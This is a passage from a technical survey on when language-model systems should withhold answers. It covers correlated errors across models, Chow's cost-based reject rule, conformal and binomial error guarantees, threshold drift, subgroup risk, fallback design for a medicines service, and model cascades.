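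The two percentages have different denominators. Suppose a second model correctly answers 70 of the 100 questions on which the first model repeats a wrong answer. If it gives the same wrong answer as the first model on 60% of the other 30, it shares 18 of the 100 errors. Tan and colleagues also required the second model to repeat the error in every sample, and free-text questions allow far more than three wrong answers. Both findings can therefore be true. The lower figure is closer to what someone building a warning system needs to know, but it comes from a single pair of models.

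Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their mistakes, even when the models have different developers and designs. The 9.6% figure may therefore be too optimistic for two of today's best models.

In more recent work on Colombian law, Manrique and colleagues found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.5's answers were more like Gemini 3.1 Pro's than Claude Sonnet 4.5's. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model got 90.5%.

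Manrique and colleagues conclude that consensus is not the way to make answers more reliable. They are right about voting, but their results are more favorable to a system that can withhold answers. All 15 models were right on 95 of the 305 questions, and all 15 were wrong on five. If a system had answered only when all 15 agreed, at least 95% of its answers would have been right, but it would have answered at most a third of the questions.

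Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, provide a formula for shared mistakes when two models judge whether a claim is true. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the share of false claims that both accept is

$$FA = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models accept 10% and 5% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 0.5% of them. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, this rises to 2.5%, five times as many.

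They tested 15 open-weight models and read each model's verdict by applying classifiers to its hidden states. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type, shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A more accurate second model may therefore help more than one chosen only because it comes from a different family. Pairing across families could help more with free-text answers, because two wrong free-text answers can differ, while two models that wrongly accept the same claim make the same mistake.

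Two other studies also found little benefit from variety. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of five models chosen for their diversity with matched groups. When four of the five models had to agree, and coverage was the same, the diverse groups gave 5.0 wrong answers per 100 questions and the matched groups gave 5.1. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates. Different models tended to miss the same questions in the same direction, with a correlation of about 0.65, and models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others.

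Asking a model about both a claim and its opposite can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. After they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, such contradictions exposed 30% to 78% of the errors that two models shared in their text answers. The check cannot catch a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, as a model with a firmly learned misconception would.

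### Checking against an outside source

Checking a trusted source can expose a mistake that every model makes. Huang's review of 116 works notes that agreement between samples is not independent evidence, whereas a search can bring in new information. Having a model write its own checking questions and answer them from memory has the same limit, because the model may repeat its original mistake.

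A search can also confirm a wrong answer. If a patient in Cardiff asks about prescription charges and the system searches for "NHS prescription charge", it may find a page about England that supports the model's wrong answer. The query has to include Wales, and the system should check the page's date as well as its text. Finding the same statement on several pages may add no evidence, because the pages may all derive from one article, as Huang points out.

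Ganesh and colleagues tested how adding retrieved Wikipedia passages changed the answers to two question sets. More answers became consistently right. Many of the remaining errors that had been the same under every prompt began to vary, because different wordings of a question retrieved different documents. They describe this as a new source of inconsistency, but it could help a warning system, which can detect errors that vary. The system would have to reword the question and search again for each sample.

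Labeling each passage with its source seems to help only a little. Huang reports an experiment with a system called Astute RAG in which source labels raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points on one question set and lowered it by 0.7 on another. The labels identify each statement's source, but the model still has to judge which source has authority.

For many high-stakes facts, the developer can make that judgement in advance. A hospital can name its formulary as the authority on doses, and an advice service can use the current legislation for deadlines. Software can then compare the number in the answer with the number in the source, without using another model to interpret either. To catch repeated errors, it has to make this comparison even when all the samples agree.

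## Where to set the threshold for withholding an answer

A disagreement score ranks answers by risk, but to use it, a developer has to pick a cut-off. The fourth premise of the argument for withholding is that a cut-off chosen on past questions will work for new ones. Before testing that premise, the developer has to decide what the cut-off should achieve, which depends on how much harm mistakes cause.

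### What an error costs and what withholding costs

Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for a program that may decline to classify an input. The aim, as *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* explains, is to keep the expected cost as low as possible. Let $p$ be the probability that an answer is wrong, $C_e$ the cost of showing a wrong answer and $C_w$ the cost of withholding any answer, with a right answer costing nothing. Showing the answer costs $p\,C_e$ on average and withholding it costs $C_w$, so the system should show it only if

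$$p < \frac{C_w}{C_e}$$

If an error is 20 times as harmful as withholding an answer, the highest acceptable chance of error is 5%. At that limit, the hospital would give up 19 right answers to stop one wrong one. Clinicians may find that trade-off easier to judge than an abstract ratio of harms.

Chow's rule needs a real probability of error, and a majority share is not one. Suppose a system draws ten samples and treats the share outside the majority as the probability of error. The smallest value above zero is 10%, so with a 5% limit the system shows only unanimous answers. If 8% of those are wrong, showing one has an expected loss of 1.6, compared with 1 for withholding it, so the system should withhold them. On easier questions, answers with nine matching samples out of ten might be wrong only 3% of the time, and the system would withhold them even though 3% is below the limit. *Multiple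 Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors.

The probability doesn't have to be accurate everywhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a 20% limit on the chance of error, it doesn't matter whether an answer is 88% or 96% likely to be right, since the program accepts it either way. A developer can therefore concentrate on estimating the error rate accurately near the limit.

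Some errors also do more harm than others. Suppose we rate the harm of withholding an answer as 1, of naming the wrong time of day for a tablet as 2, and of giving a wrong warfarin dose as 200. The system should then answer the tablet question only if the probability of error is below 50%, and the warfarin question only if it is below 0.5%. A single threshold would be too strict for the tablet question, too lax for the warfarin question, or both.

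*Beyond Accuracy* (Doshi, 2026) lists types of medical statement that could harm a patient who acted on them, including instructions to start or stop a treatment, contraindications, doses, advice on urgency and mentions of high-risk drugs. A developer could set a separate threshold for each type. But Doshi's software finds these statements by matching phrases, uses weights set by hand, and was intended for comparing models, not for setting thresholds. The small FLAN-T5 models in the main test never stated a dose, so that test provides no evidence about doses, which may be the most important category.

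Withholding an answer can also cause harm. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the cost of rejection vary with the input. If a patient who has had chest tightness for hours asks whether to wait at home, a bare refusal might delay an ambulance. With costs of 10 for withholding and 100 for an error, Chow's rule allows an answer with up to a 10% chance of error, compared with 1% if withholding cost 1. The calculation is correct, but the outcome is poor because the patient is exposed to a higher risk of error. This suggests that the hospital should improve the message patients see when an answer is withheld, which would lower the cost of withholding.

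### Reading a risk-coverage curve

To see how error changes with the threshold, the developer tries each possible threshold on the calibration set and plots selective risk against coverage, producing a risk-coverage curve.

The invented example below has 500 calibration questions. For each one, the system generates an answer by greedy decoding, draws ten more samples and counts how many match that answer. This count is the answer's score, and the system withholds any answer that scores below the threshold.

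| Matches required | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk | Error rate among the answers this row adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 6 | 16% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 9 or more | 140 | 14 | 28% | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| 8 or more | 200 | 24 | 40% | 12.0% | 16.7% |
| 7 or more | 250 | 38 | 50% | 15.2% | 28.0% |
| 5 or more | 340 | 70 | 68% | 20.6% | 35.6% |
| None | 500 | 170 | 100% | 34.0% | 62.5% |

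Chow's rule applies to the last column, not to selective risk. Suppose an error is seven times as bad as a withheld answer, so the limit is 14.3%. The 60 answers with exactly eight matches are wrong 16.7% of the time, so the system should withhold them, even though requiring eight matches gives a selective risk of 12%, which is below the limit. Counting 7 for each error and 1 for each withheld answer, the total loss is lower with nine matches required (458, from 14 errors and 360 withheld answers) than with eight (468) or ten (462).

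With an error penalty of 20, the best policy in this example is to withhold every answer, because even answers with ten matches are wrong more than 5% of the time.

Reporting only one side of the trade-off can make a useless filter look good. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) notes that withholding answers at random reduces the rate of hallucinations without improving any decision. If the system here withheld half its answers at random, users would see about 85 wrong answers instead of 170, but each answer shown would still have a 34% chance of being wrong.

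The share of withheld answers that would have been wrong also matters. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) tested prompting methods that have a model check its own answer before committing to it. One of them withheld 12.3% of questions and cut wrong answers by about a third. The ordinary model had got only 31.3% of the withheld questions wrong, so more than two thirds of the withheld answers would have been right. By Chow's reasoning, this is worthwhile on average if an error is more than about 3.2 times as harmful as a withheld answer. Errors in a hospital probably exceed that ratio easily, but errors in a trivia app don't.

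### Conformal abstention and what it guarantees

A threshold may perform well on 500 questions by chance. Conformal methods add a margin to account for this, without assuming anything about how the scores relate to errors. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues applied a conformal method to repeated sampling, using the number of matching answers as the score.

For a threshold $\lambda$, let $L_n(\lambda)$ be the share of the $n$ calibration questions that the system would answer wrongly. A withheld answer counts as no loss at all. The method picks the lowest $\lambda$ for which

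$$\frac{n}{n+1}L_n(\lambda)+\frac{1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the target. If $w$ is the number of wrong answers shown, the left side is $(w+1)/(n+1)$. The formula adds the next question to the calibration set and assumes the worst about it, namely that the system will answer it wrongly.

This works if the new question is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every order of the $n+1$ questions is equally likely. The model is then as likely to answer the new question wrongly as any of the old ones. A random sample of last month's questions to a hospital service would roughly meet this condition if next month's questions are similar, but a set of exam questions would not.

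With 500 calibration questions and a 5% target, the formula limits $w$ to at most 24, since 25/501 is just under 5% and 26/501 is over it. In the invented example, the system would therefore require eight matches. It would answer 200 questions and get exactly 24 wrong, so 12% of the answers it gave would be wrong.

The system's 5% guarantee is valid, but a patient who sees an answer has a 12% chance of seeing a wrong one, because the guarantee covers all questions, including the 300 that the system did not answer. It would still hold if the system answered only 30 questions and got 24 of them wrong. Readers of a product description that claims an "error rate below 5%" therefore need to know whether the 5% is a share of all questions or only of the answered ones.

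This happened in the experiments of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, who used Google's Gemini Pro, a model long obsolete. They report the share of all questions the system answered wrongly and the share for which it withheld an answer. Dividing the share answered wrongly by the share answered gives the approximate selective risk in the last column. One of the scores, the expected match count, is a version of the match count that uses the model's token probabilities and can be fractional.

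| Question set and target | Score | Withheld | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 20% | Expected match count | 11.5% | 14.2% | 16% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Expected match count | 65.3% | 7.1% | 20% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Probability of the answer's text | 54.4% | 6.2% | 14% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Match count | 40.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Probability of the answer's text | 61.4% | 3.8% | 10% |

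Every row meets its target, but on TriviaQA, tightening the target from 20% to 10% raised the error rate among the answers shown. The system withheld answers to another 54% of the questions, and only about 13% of those answers were wrong, a lower rate than among the answers it kept. It met the stricter target by answering fewer questions. Near the top of the scale, small differences in the expected match count evidently had little to do with whether an answer was right.

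The plain match count did even worse on TriviaQA at the 10% target, where it withheld every answer. Wrong answers with the maximum score must have made up about a tenth or more of all the questions. The match count did very well on Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when somebody could have visited a place. Agreement can therefore be an excellent or a bad basis for a threshold depending on the kind of question, and the conformal guarantee looks the same either way.

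The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn. If a particular set happens to produce unusually few wrong answers, the threshold will be too loose for as long as the system uses it. To be 95% confident that the true rate of wrong answers over all questions is below 5%, the developer could allow only 16 wrong answers in 500, instead of 24.

### Bounding the error rate among shown answers

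A user cares about selective risk, and several methods bound it directly. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *COIN*, and Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, use nearly the same procedure. For each candidate threshold, the software counts the calibration answers that the system would show, $m$, and the wrong ones among them, $w$. It then calculates the highest error rate $U$ that is still compatible with so few errors, known as the Clopper-Pearson limit:

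$$\sum_{i=0}^{w}\binom{m}{i}U^i(1-U)^{m-i}=\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of being wrong, such as 5%. The system uses the most permissive threshold whose $U$ is within the target. If there is none, it answers nothing.

For the 200 answers with at least eight matches, of which 24 were wrong, $U$ is about 16.5%. For the 80 answers with ten matches, $U$ is about 14%, nearly twice the observed error rate of 7.5%, because the sample is small.

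Trying many thresholds and keeping the best one makes it more likely that the chosen threshold only looks good by chance, so a strict version divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds, $K$. Even if every shown answer is correct, a threshold then needs at least $m$ shown answers to pass, where $m$ is the smallest whole number for which $(1-\alpha)^m\le\delta/K$. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) gives 44 for a 10% target error rate ($\alpha=0.1$) with ten thresholds and 90% confidence ($\delta=0.1$). The same formula gives the other values in this table.

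| Target for selective risk | One threshold, 95% confidence | Ten thresholds, 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 919 |

These counts apply only if none of the shown answers is wrong, and a real system will make some errors. With five errors, meeting a 5% target at one threshold takes 208 shown answers instead of 59. Meeting the 0.5% limit for warfarin doses would take hundreds of shown answers about warfarin with no errors, and few hospitals could collect that many.

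Dong and Shinnou tested their method with semantic entropy from ten samples on seven older open-weight models, repeating each test on 100 random splits of the data. With a target error rate of 5% on TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B answered 72% of the questions with an average error rate of 4.2%. For Qwen2.5 3B, the method found no acceptable threshold in 34 of the 100 splits, and the model answered only 24% of the questions in the others. When the method used a looser formula for the limit, based on Hoeffding's inequality, it found no acceptable threshold on any split for six of the seven models, so those models would answer no questions.

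These guarantees have gaps. Dong and Shinnou prove theirs for a list of thresholds fixed in advance, but the software they ran tries every score in the calibration set and doesn't divide $\delta$. They argue that this is justified because selective risk changes almost steadily with the threshold, which is plausible but weaker than a proof. The guarantee also covers all calibration attempts together, including those that end with no threshold. With Vicuna 13B on the multiple-choice set CommonsenseQA, only 14 of 100 splits produced a threshold at the 5% target, and the average error rate in those was 5.5%, partly because luck helped them pass.

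Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, explain why selective risk is harder to bound than the total number of errors. Showing more answers can never reduce the total number of errors, but it can raise or lower selective risk, because each wrong answer raises it and each right one lowers it. One published rule uses a running score that falls by $\alpha$ for every right answer shown and rises by $1-\alpha$ for every wrong one, and it picks the most permissive threshold at which the score is $-1$ or lower. With a 5% target ($\alpha = 0.05$), it takes 19 right answers to offset one wrong one. Because the score moves up and down, the rule tends to pick a threshold where the score happens to be low.

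They built an example with 25 calibration questions and a 20% target in which this rule has a true error rate of 20.8%. The excess is small even though the example was designed to produce one, so the finding matters more for what a company may claim than for what patients experience. Their own method starts from a threshold certified on separate data and loosens it only slightly, and it can withhold answers unnecessarily. Qwen2.5 32B was wrong on 16% of CommonsenseQA questions when it answered all of them, so a 20% target required no withholding, yet the certified system answered only 78%. Learn then Test, an older and simpler testing procedure, answered more questions than their method in 51 of 60 comparisons.

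All of these methods count an answer as wrong only if the grading software marks it wrong. For Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA, Dong and Shinnou report an overall error rate of 12.5%, so the system can answer every question and still meet a 20% target. In the tests by Wang, Ye and colleagues, the same model could answer only about 35% of TriviaQA questions before its error rate reached 20%. The set-ups differ in several ways, but grading probably explains much of the gap, because Dong and Shinnou accept any answer whose sentence similarity to the key is at least 0.6. If a hospital certified a 5% error rate with a lenient grader, the true error rate could be much higher.

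Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested automatic graders by checking 100 pairs of answers from each question set by hand. On Temporal Sequences, a standard word-overlap measure misjudged 45 of the pairs, and the best grader they found, a prompted language model, misjudged four. They calculate that the true error rate on that set could be up to five percentage points above the measured one, a gap as large as the 5% target.

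### Targets that no threshold can reach

A developer can find out whether a target is realistic before calibrating anything. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the smallest share of questions that any system must withhold. Suppose a model is wrong on a share $\mu$ of questions and the target for selective risk is $\alpha$. At best, every withheld answer is a wrong one. Withholding a share $x$ then leaves $\mu-x$ errors among $1-x$ answers, and setting the ratio equal to $\alpha$ gives

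$$x=\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

The invented system, which gets 34% of its answers wrong, would have to withhold at least 31% of them to reach a 5% error rate among the rest. Five of the six open-weight models that Kotte tested were wrong on 44% of TriviaQA questions on average. At that rate, a 10% target means withholding at least 38% of answers. Real systems have to withhold more, since no score picks out only wrong answers. Kotte could certify only 7% to 11% of 716 combinations of model, task, score and target, depending on the formula for the limit, with targets of 20% or less.

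An acceptably low overall error rate is not sufficient. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether entropy scores could meet strict targets on three question sets: TriviaQA, the biomedical set BioASQ, and MedicalQA, which turns medical exam questions into open ones. Four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters each answered every question once at temperature 0.1, then ten times at temperature 1 to calculate semantic entropy.

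With Ministral 8B on BioASQ, semantic entropy had a fairly high AUROC of 0.81, but no threshold brought the error rate below 15% while the system still answered a useful share of the questions. Phillips and colleagues call this a risk floor. Many answers, right and wrong, had an entropy of zero because their samples agreed, and even the strictest threshold lets all of them through. The floor is therefore the error rate among unanimous answers, which depends on how often the model repeats the same error in every sample. The floor varies by model, and on TriviaQA, Llama 3.2 3B got below 15% with semantic entropy alone.

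A correctness probe was added to separate answers that tie at zero entropy. Like the semantic entropy probes of Kossen and colleagues, it reads the model's hidden state, but it learns from graded answers to predict whether the answer will be right, so it can flag an answer even when every sample agrees. When Qwen3 4B answered TriviaQA questions, the probe gave a wide range of scores to answers with zero entropy, and it often rated the wrong ones as riskier. For Ministral on BioASQ, combining the probe with the entropy score in a second classifier lowered the floor.

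Phillips and colleagues conclude that adding the probe generally helps. That is fair as an average over all the entropy scores they tried, some of which were weak, but the benefit is less clear for semantic entropy, the strongest score. They measured the average gap between the target error rate and the rate the system achieved, for targets from 5% to 30%. The table shows this gap in percentage points for semantic entropy alone and with the probe added.

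| Model | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.1, then 4.9 | 7.3, then 9.5 | 33.2, then 41.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.5, then 7.7 | 19.7, then 38.9 | 59.8, then 37.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 21.5, then 5.7 | 9.4, then 7.9 | 51.9, then 65.7 |
| Ministral 8B | 3.6, then 2.9 | 7.1, then 6.1 | 19.6, then 53.2 |

The probe narrowed the gap between the actual and target error rates in five of the 12 cases and widened it in seven, though by this measure an error rate below the target counts as just as bad as one above it. The probe improved the area under the risk-coverage curve in seven cases. The calibration and test sets had only 150 questions each, so some of these differences are noise.

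Phillips and colleagues point out that MedicalQA is an exception, and it is the dataset closest to a real high-stakes use. They explain that the probe is harder to calibrate when the model is usually wrong. The models answered only 17% to 23% of these questions correctly, so by Kotte's formula even a 30% target error rate means withholding at least two thirds of the answers. No score could have made these models useful here, so the result is a reason to test the probe on a stronger model rather than give up on it.

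### When the questions or the model change

All the guarantees so far assume that new questions resemble the calibration set. Kotte tested cases where they don't by setting a threshold on one data set and using it on another, such as going from TriviaQA to a harder set of Google searches. The system missed the target error rate of 10% in 14 of 16 transfers, and in the other two it withheld almost every answer. The new sets were very hard, with error rates of 40% or more before any withholding, so the test is closer to launching a service in a new field than to ordinary drift in the questions.

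A system can also adjust its threshold as it goes, becoming stricter after errors and looser after a run of correct answers. In Kotte's tests of gradual change, this cut the number of settings that missed the target from 15 of 25 to one. It didn't help when the data set changed abruptly, and 14 of the 16 transfers still missed the target at every adjustment speed. The method controls errors as a share of all questions, so it has the same weakness as the conformal guarantee.

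One monitor did keep selective risk within the target on all 16 transfers. It shows answers only while the evidence so far certifies them, and it must be given the correct answer to every question, including questions whose answers it withheld. Kotte proves that this feedback is necessary if the questions can change arbitrarily. A system that gets feedback only on the answers it shows has to show users some answers before it can learn whether they are safe.

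A hospital would have experts check a random sample of questions, including withheld ones, as large as reviewers' time allows. With a small sample, problems take longer to detect. Suppose the experts check 100 shown answers a month and raise an alarm if they find ten or more errors. If the true error rate is 5%, they will raise a false alarm in about 3% of months. If the rate has doubled to 10%, they will raise the alarm in only about 55% of months.

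A new model version can invalidate a threshold even if the questions stay the same. Dong and Shinnou state that their guarantee requires the model and its sampling settings to stay fixed. If an update makes answers more uniform, every disagreement score falls and more answers pass the old threshold, possibly including more repeated errors. Changing the prompt can also invalidate the threshold. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) found that even accurate models often fail to abstain on medical questions when they are uncertain, and that adding an explicit option to abstain made them more uncertain and safer. That is a good reason to add the option, but the threshold then needs to be recalibrated.

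Recalibrating after an update takes fairly little work because the questions and answer key already exist. The hospital has to sample the new model on all 500 questions and grade the new answers. Between updates, it can monitor coverage, which requires no grading. If a system that normally answers 80% of questions suddenly answers 90%, something has changed. Steady coverage doesn't prove that the answers are still reliable, since they may have become wrong without becoming inconsistent.

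### Groups that the average hides

A threshold can meet its target overall and still let through too many wrong answers on the questions the model handles worst. Suppose 90% of the answers that a public advice service shows are about England, and 4% of those are wrong. The other 10% are about Wales, and 14% of those are wrong because the model keeps giving the English rule. The overall selective risk is exactly 5%, so every method described above would accept this threshold, even though Welsh users would see more than three times as many errors per answer as English users. If the service then advertised in Wales until half of the answers it showed were about Welsh rules, the overall risk would rise to 9% even though the model had not changed.

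The AUROC of semantic entropy varied widely between medical specialties in Testoni and Calixto's tests, so a single threshold could filter errors well in some departments and hardly at all in others.

The obvious remedy is a separate threshold for each group. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* proposed a similar method for classifiers, using one threshold per class of data to compensate for errors in the estimated probabilities. The service has to identify which group a question belongs to, which may require asking the user. Each group also needs its own calibration questions. To be 95% confident that ten groups all meet a 5% error target, testing one threshold per group, the developer needs at least 104 shown answers per group with no errors. There may not be enough questions for a rare disease or a small language community.

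A separate threshold also cannot catch the English rule when every sample repeats it. The developer learns from calibrating on Welsh questions that no acceptable threshold exists for them, and the system can then withhold those answers until it has a better source.

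## What the system does instead of answering

The fifth premise of the argument for withholding is that whatever replaces a withheld answer is better than the answer. In the hospital example at the start, the system withheld 20 answers, 13 of which were right. A fallback that answers all 20 questions must get more than 13 right to be better than showing the model's answers. Refusing all 20 questions gives no right answers but prevents seven errors. By Chow's rule, refusing is better than showing the answers if an error does more than about three times as much harm as a refusal.

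### Matching the fallback to the cause

| Why the samples disagree | Fallback | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The question lacks a detail that the user knows | Ask for the detail | The user gives up or guesses |
| The model lacks a fact that a trusted source contains | Search the source and answer again | The search finds the wrong page |
| The samples agree on one part and differ on another | Show only the agreed part | The missing part would have qualified it |
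| The reasoning is too hard for the model | Call a stronger model | The stronger model fails too |
| The wording or detail varies, but an official answer exists | Show approved text | The text does not fit this user's case |
| The evidence or the law is unsettled | Refuse and explain why | The user asks somewhere worse |
| The answer requires judgement about one person's situation | Escalate to a person | The reply comes too late |

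The disagreement score doesn't identify why the answers disagree, so a system has to look at the clusters or try the quick remedies first. Medical services have good reason to start by asking the user to clarify the question. *Beyond Agreeable Chatbots* notes that patients' questions are often incomplete or ambiguous, and that models tend to give an agreeable answer rather than look for the missing context.

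Searching only after disagreement limits the extra work to the questions that need it. In *Rethinking LLM Verification*, Jain, Gupta and colleagues apply this idea to multiple-choice medical questions. They let GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1 abstain, and bring in a structured store of medical knowledge only when the model abstains. The models were less confident on the questions where they abstained, which suggests that the extra knowledge is used on the questions that need it.

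Showing only the part of an answer that the samples agree on can be risky. If five samples agree that a patient should take a tablet with food but differ on the dose, the system can safely show the advice about food and withhold the dose. But if all five say that ibuprofen helps back pain and only two warn about stomach ulcers, showing only the agreed part is dangerous because it leaves out the warning. A system should show part of an answer only if nothing in the withheld part could change how the user acts on the part shown.

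### A decision sequence for a medicines service

The sequence below is one way to combine these fallbacks. The limits are illustrative.

```
on question Q:
    if urgent(Q):             # fixed rules; also run on every reply
        show "Call 999 now"; stop
    if Q lacks age, pregnancy or other medicines:
        ask for them once
    start a 20-second timer   # when it runs out, go to FALLBACK
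    evidence = none
    for attempt in 1, 2:
        samples = five answers to Q, using evidence
        if any sample is missing or the comparison fails:
            go to FALLBACK
        if the samples agree:
            if the formulary confirms the doses and warnings:
                show the answer; stop
            go to FALLBACK
        evidence = formulary entries for Q
        if evidence is empty: go to FALLBACK

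FALLBACK:
    if a pharmacist-approved text fits Q: show it; stop
    say which point is unsettled
    give the number of a pharmacist who is available now
    send Q and the samples to the pharmacist
```

The urgency rule comes first because a person who has taken an overdose should not have to wait for five samples or answer a question about their age. It uses fixed checks, such as a list of phrases about overdoses, breathing trouble and chest pain, so it still works when the model is down. The list should favour false alarms over missed emergencies, but it will still miss people who describe an emergency in unusual words, so the page should always display the emergency number.

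OpenAI's ChatGPT Health also advises people on how urgently they need care. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues, 2026) describes its recommendations as ranging from monitoring at home to immediate emergency care. This description doesn't cover how often the service recommends the right level of care.

The formulary check runs even when all five samples agree, to catch errors that all the samples share. The developer should also calibrate the whole sequence, because a threshold tested on one attempt will let through more errors when the system is allowed two attempts.

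### Why the system must not retry until the samples agree

When the samples disagree, the simplest response is to draw another five and hope. Suppose the system shows an answer only if all five samples match, and tries again otherwise. If $u$ is the chance that one set is unanimous, the chance of showing an answer within $r$ tries is

$$1-(1-u)^r$$

This approaches 1 as $r$ grows, so the system eventually answers every question. For the sotorasib question, with odds of 0.64 to 0.36, $u$ is about 11%. The table gives the chance that the user sees the wrong mutation.

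| | One try | Up to three tries | Until the samples agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model favours the right answer | 0.6% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| The model favours the wrong answer | 10.7% | 28.7% | 94.7% |

Retrying turns the check into a compute-heavy majority vote that uses about 44 samples on average. It could look good in testing, because when the model usually gives the right answer to a question, users nearly always get that answer. But the check was meant to protect users on questions where the model usually gives a wrong answer, and retrying removes that protection.

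A limit on retries reduces this problem but doesn't solve it. Each retry also has to bring in something new, such as a source, a detail from the user or a different model. The same problem arises if a user who gets a refusal keeps pressing "ask again", so the system should remember a recent refusal and not treat the repeat as a new question.

*Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) describes a system for responding to cyberattacks. The model proposes several actions and predicts how long recovery would take after each. If the predictions differ too much, the system tests an action in a digital twin, a virtual copy of the network, and adds the result to the prompt before the model tries again. Recovery was up to 30% faster than with leading models of the time.

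They also prove that a developer can set the threshold to keep the probability that a hallucinated action passes the check at or below a chosen level. The proof covers only one set of proposals, but the loop may produce several. If every round produced a bad set, and each had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed within five rounds would be 23%. New evidence should improve the later proposals, but the proof does not guarantee this.

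### When the checker fails

When checking software fails, it can give an answer the best possible score, as if the samples had agreed. If four of the five model calls time out, the remaining sample forms a single cluster, and the entropy is zero. If the software counts only the contradictions it finds in the judge model's output, and it can't read that output, it counts none.

The system should withhold an answer if its score is missing. It should show an answer only after confirming that all the samples arrived and all the comparisons ran. Showing answers when the check is unavailable does the most damage during an outage, when every answer goes out unchecked to users who believe the answers are being checked.

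If the system withholds answers during an outage, every question goes to the fallback at once. The approved texts and phone numbers should be stored on a separate system that keeps working, and the service needs an alarm so that staff know to expect more calls.

### Cascades: passing hard questions to a stronger model

In a cascade, a cheap model answers first, and the system calls a more expensive one only if the first answer seems unreliable. In *Large Language Model Cascades with Mixture of Thought Representations for Cost-efficient Reasoning*, Yue, Zhao and colleagues (2023) drew about 20 samples from GPT-3.5 Turbo for each question and called GPT-4 if too few of them agreed. GPT-4 cost 30 times as much per output token at the time. Over six sets of reasoning problems, the best version of the cascade got 92.7% right, compared with 93.1% for GPT-4 alone, and cost 39% as much.

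That version had GPT-3.5 solve each problem both in prose and as a Python program. With only one prose prompt, the cascade reached 90.4% at about the same cost. A second prose prompt often led to the same mistake, while the program tended to go wrong differently, so some errors that two prose prompts would have repeated showed up as disagreement. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails when the cheap model is confidently wrong.

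They also tried giving GPT-4 the two conflicting answers as hints. On the problems that reached GPT-4, the hints raised its accuracy from 89.2% to 91.0% on one set but lowered it from 89.1% to 86.7% on another and from 77.4% to 72.7% on a third. A system that escalates to another model should probably send the question without the conflicting answers.

Both models are obsolete, and later results are more mixed. In *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades*, Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith (2025) had several different small models answer each question once, and called Llama 3.1 70B if they disagreed. With 40% of the large model's computation, this cascade scored 84.3% on questions about a supplied passage, against 82.7% for the large model. On trivia questions without a passage, it scored only 75.0%, against 80.7%. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine without supplying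 the leaflet is also asking without a passage.

**What sampling does to the savings.** The cheap model's samples cost money on every question, including the easy ones. If the system draws $k$ samples, escalates a share $r$ of questions, and one call to the large model costs $\gamma$ times as much as one to the small model, the cascade is cheaper than always calling the large model only if

$$k + r\gamma < \gamma, \quad\text{or}\quad \gamma > \frac{k}{1-r}$$

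*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* derives this condition and shows how easily a cascade can fail to meet it. On school mathematics, a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters got 37.2% of the questions right, one with 12 billion got 48.4%, and a cascade that escalated 56% of the questions from the small model to the large one got 52.8%. The cascade beat the large model because it kept some right answers from the small model on questions the large model would have got wrong. But with ten samples it cost 39% more than the large model alone. In a later run with five samples, the cascade cost less than the large model and was at least as accurate.

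An ordinary cascade sends the last model's answer to the user unchecked. A high-stakes service should check that answer too, which changes the cost calculation. If the service would draw $m$ samples from the large model even without a cascade, the cascade saves money when $\gamma > k/(m(1-r))$. With five samples from each model and 30% of questions escalated, the large model only has to cost about 1.4 times as much as the small one.

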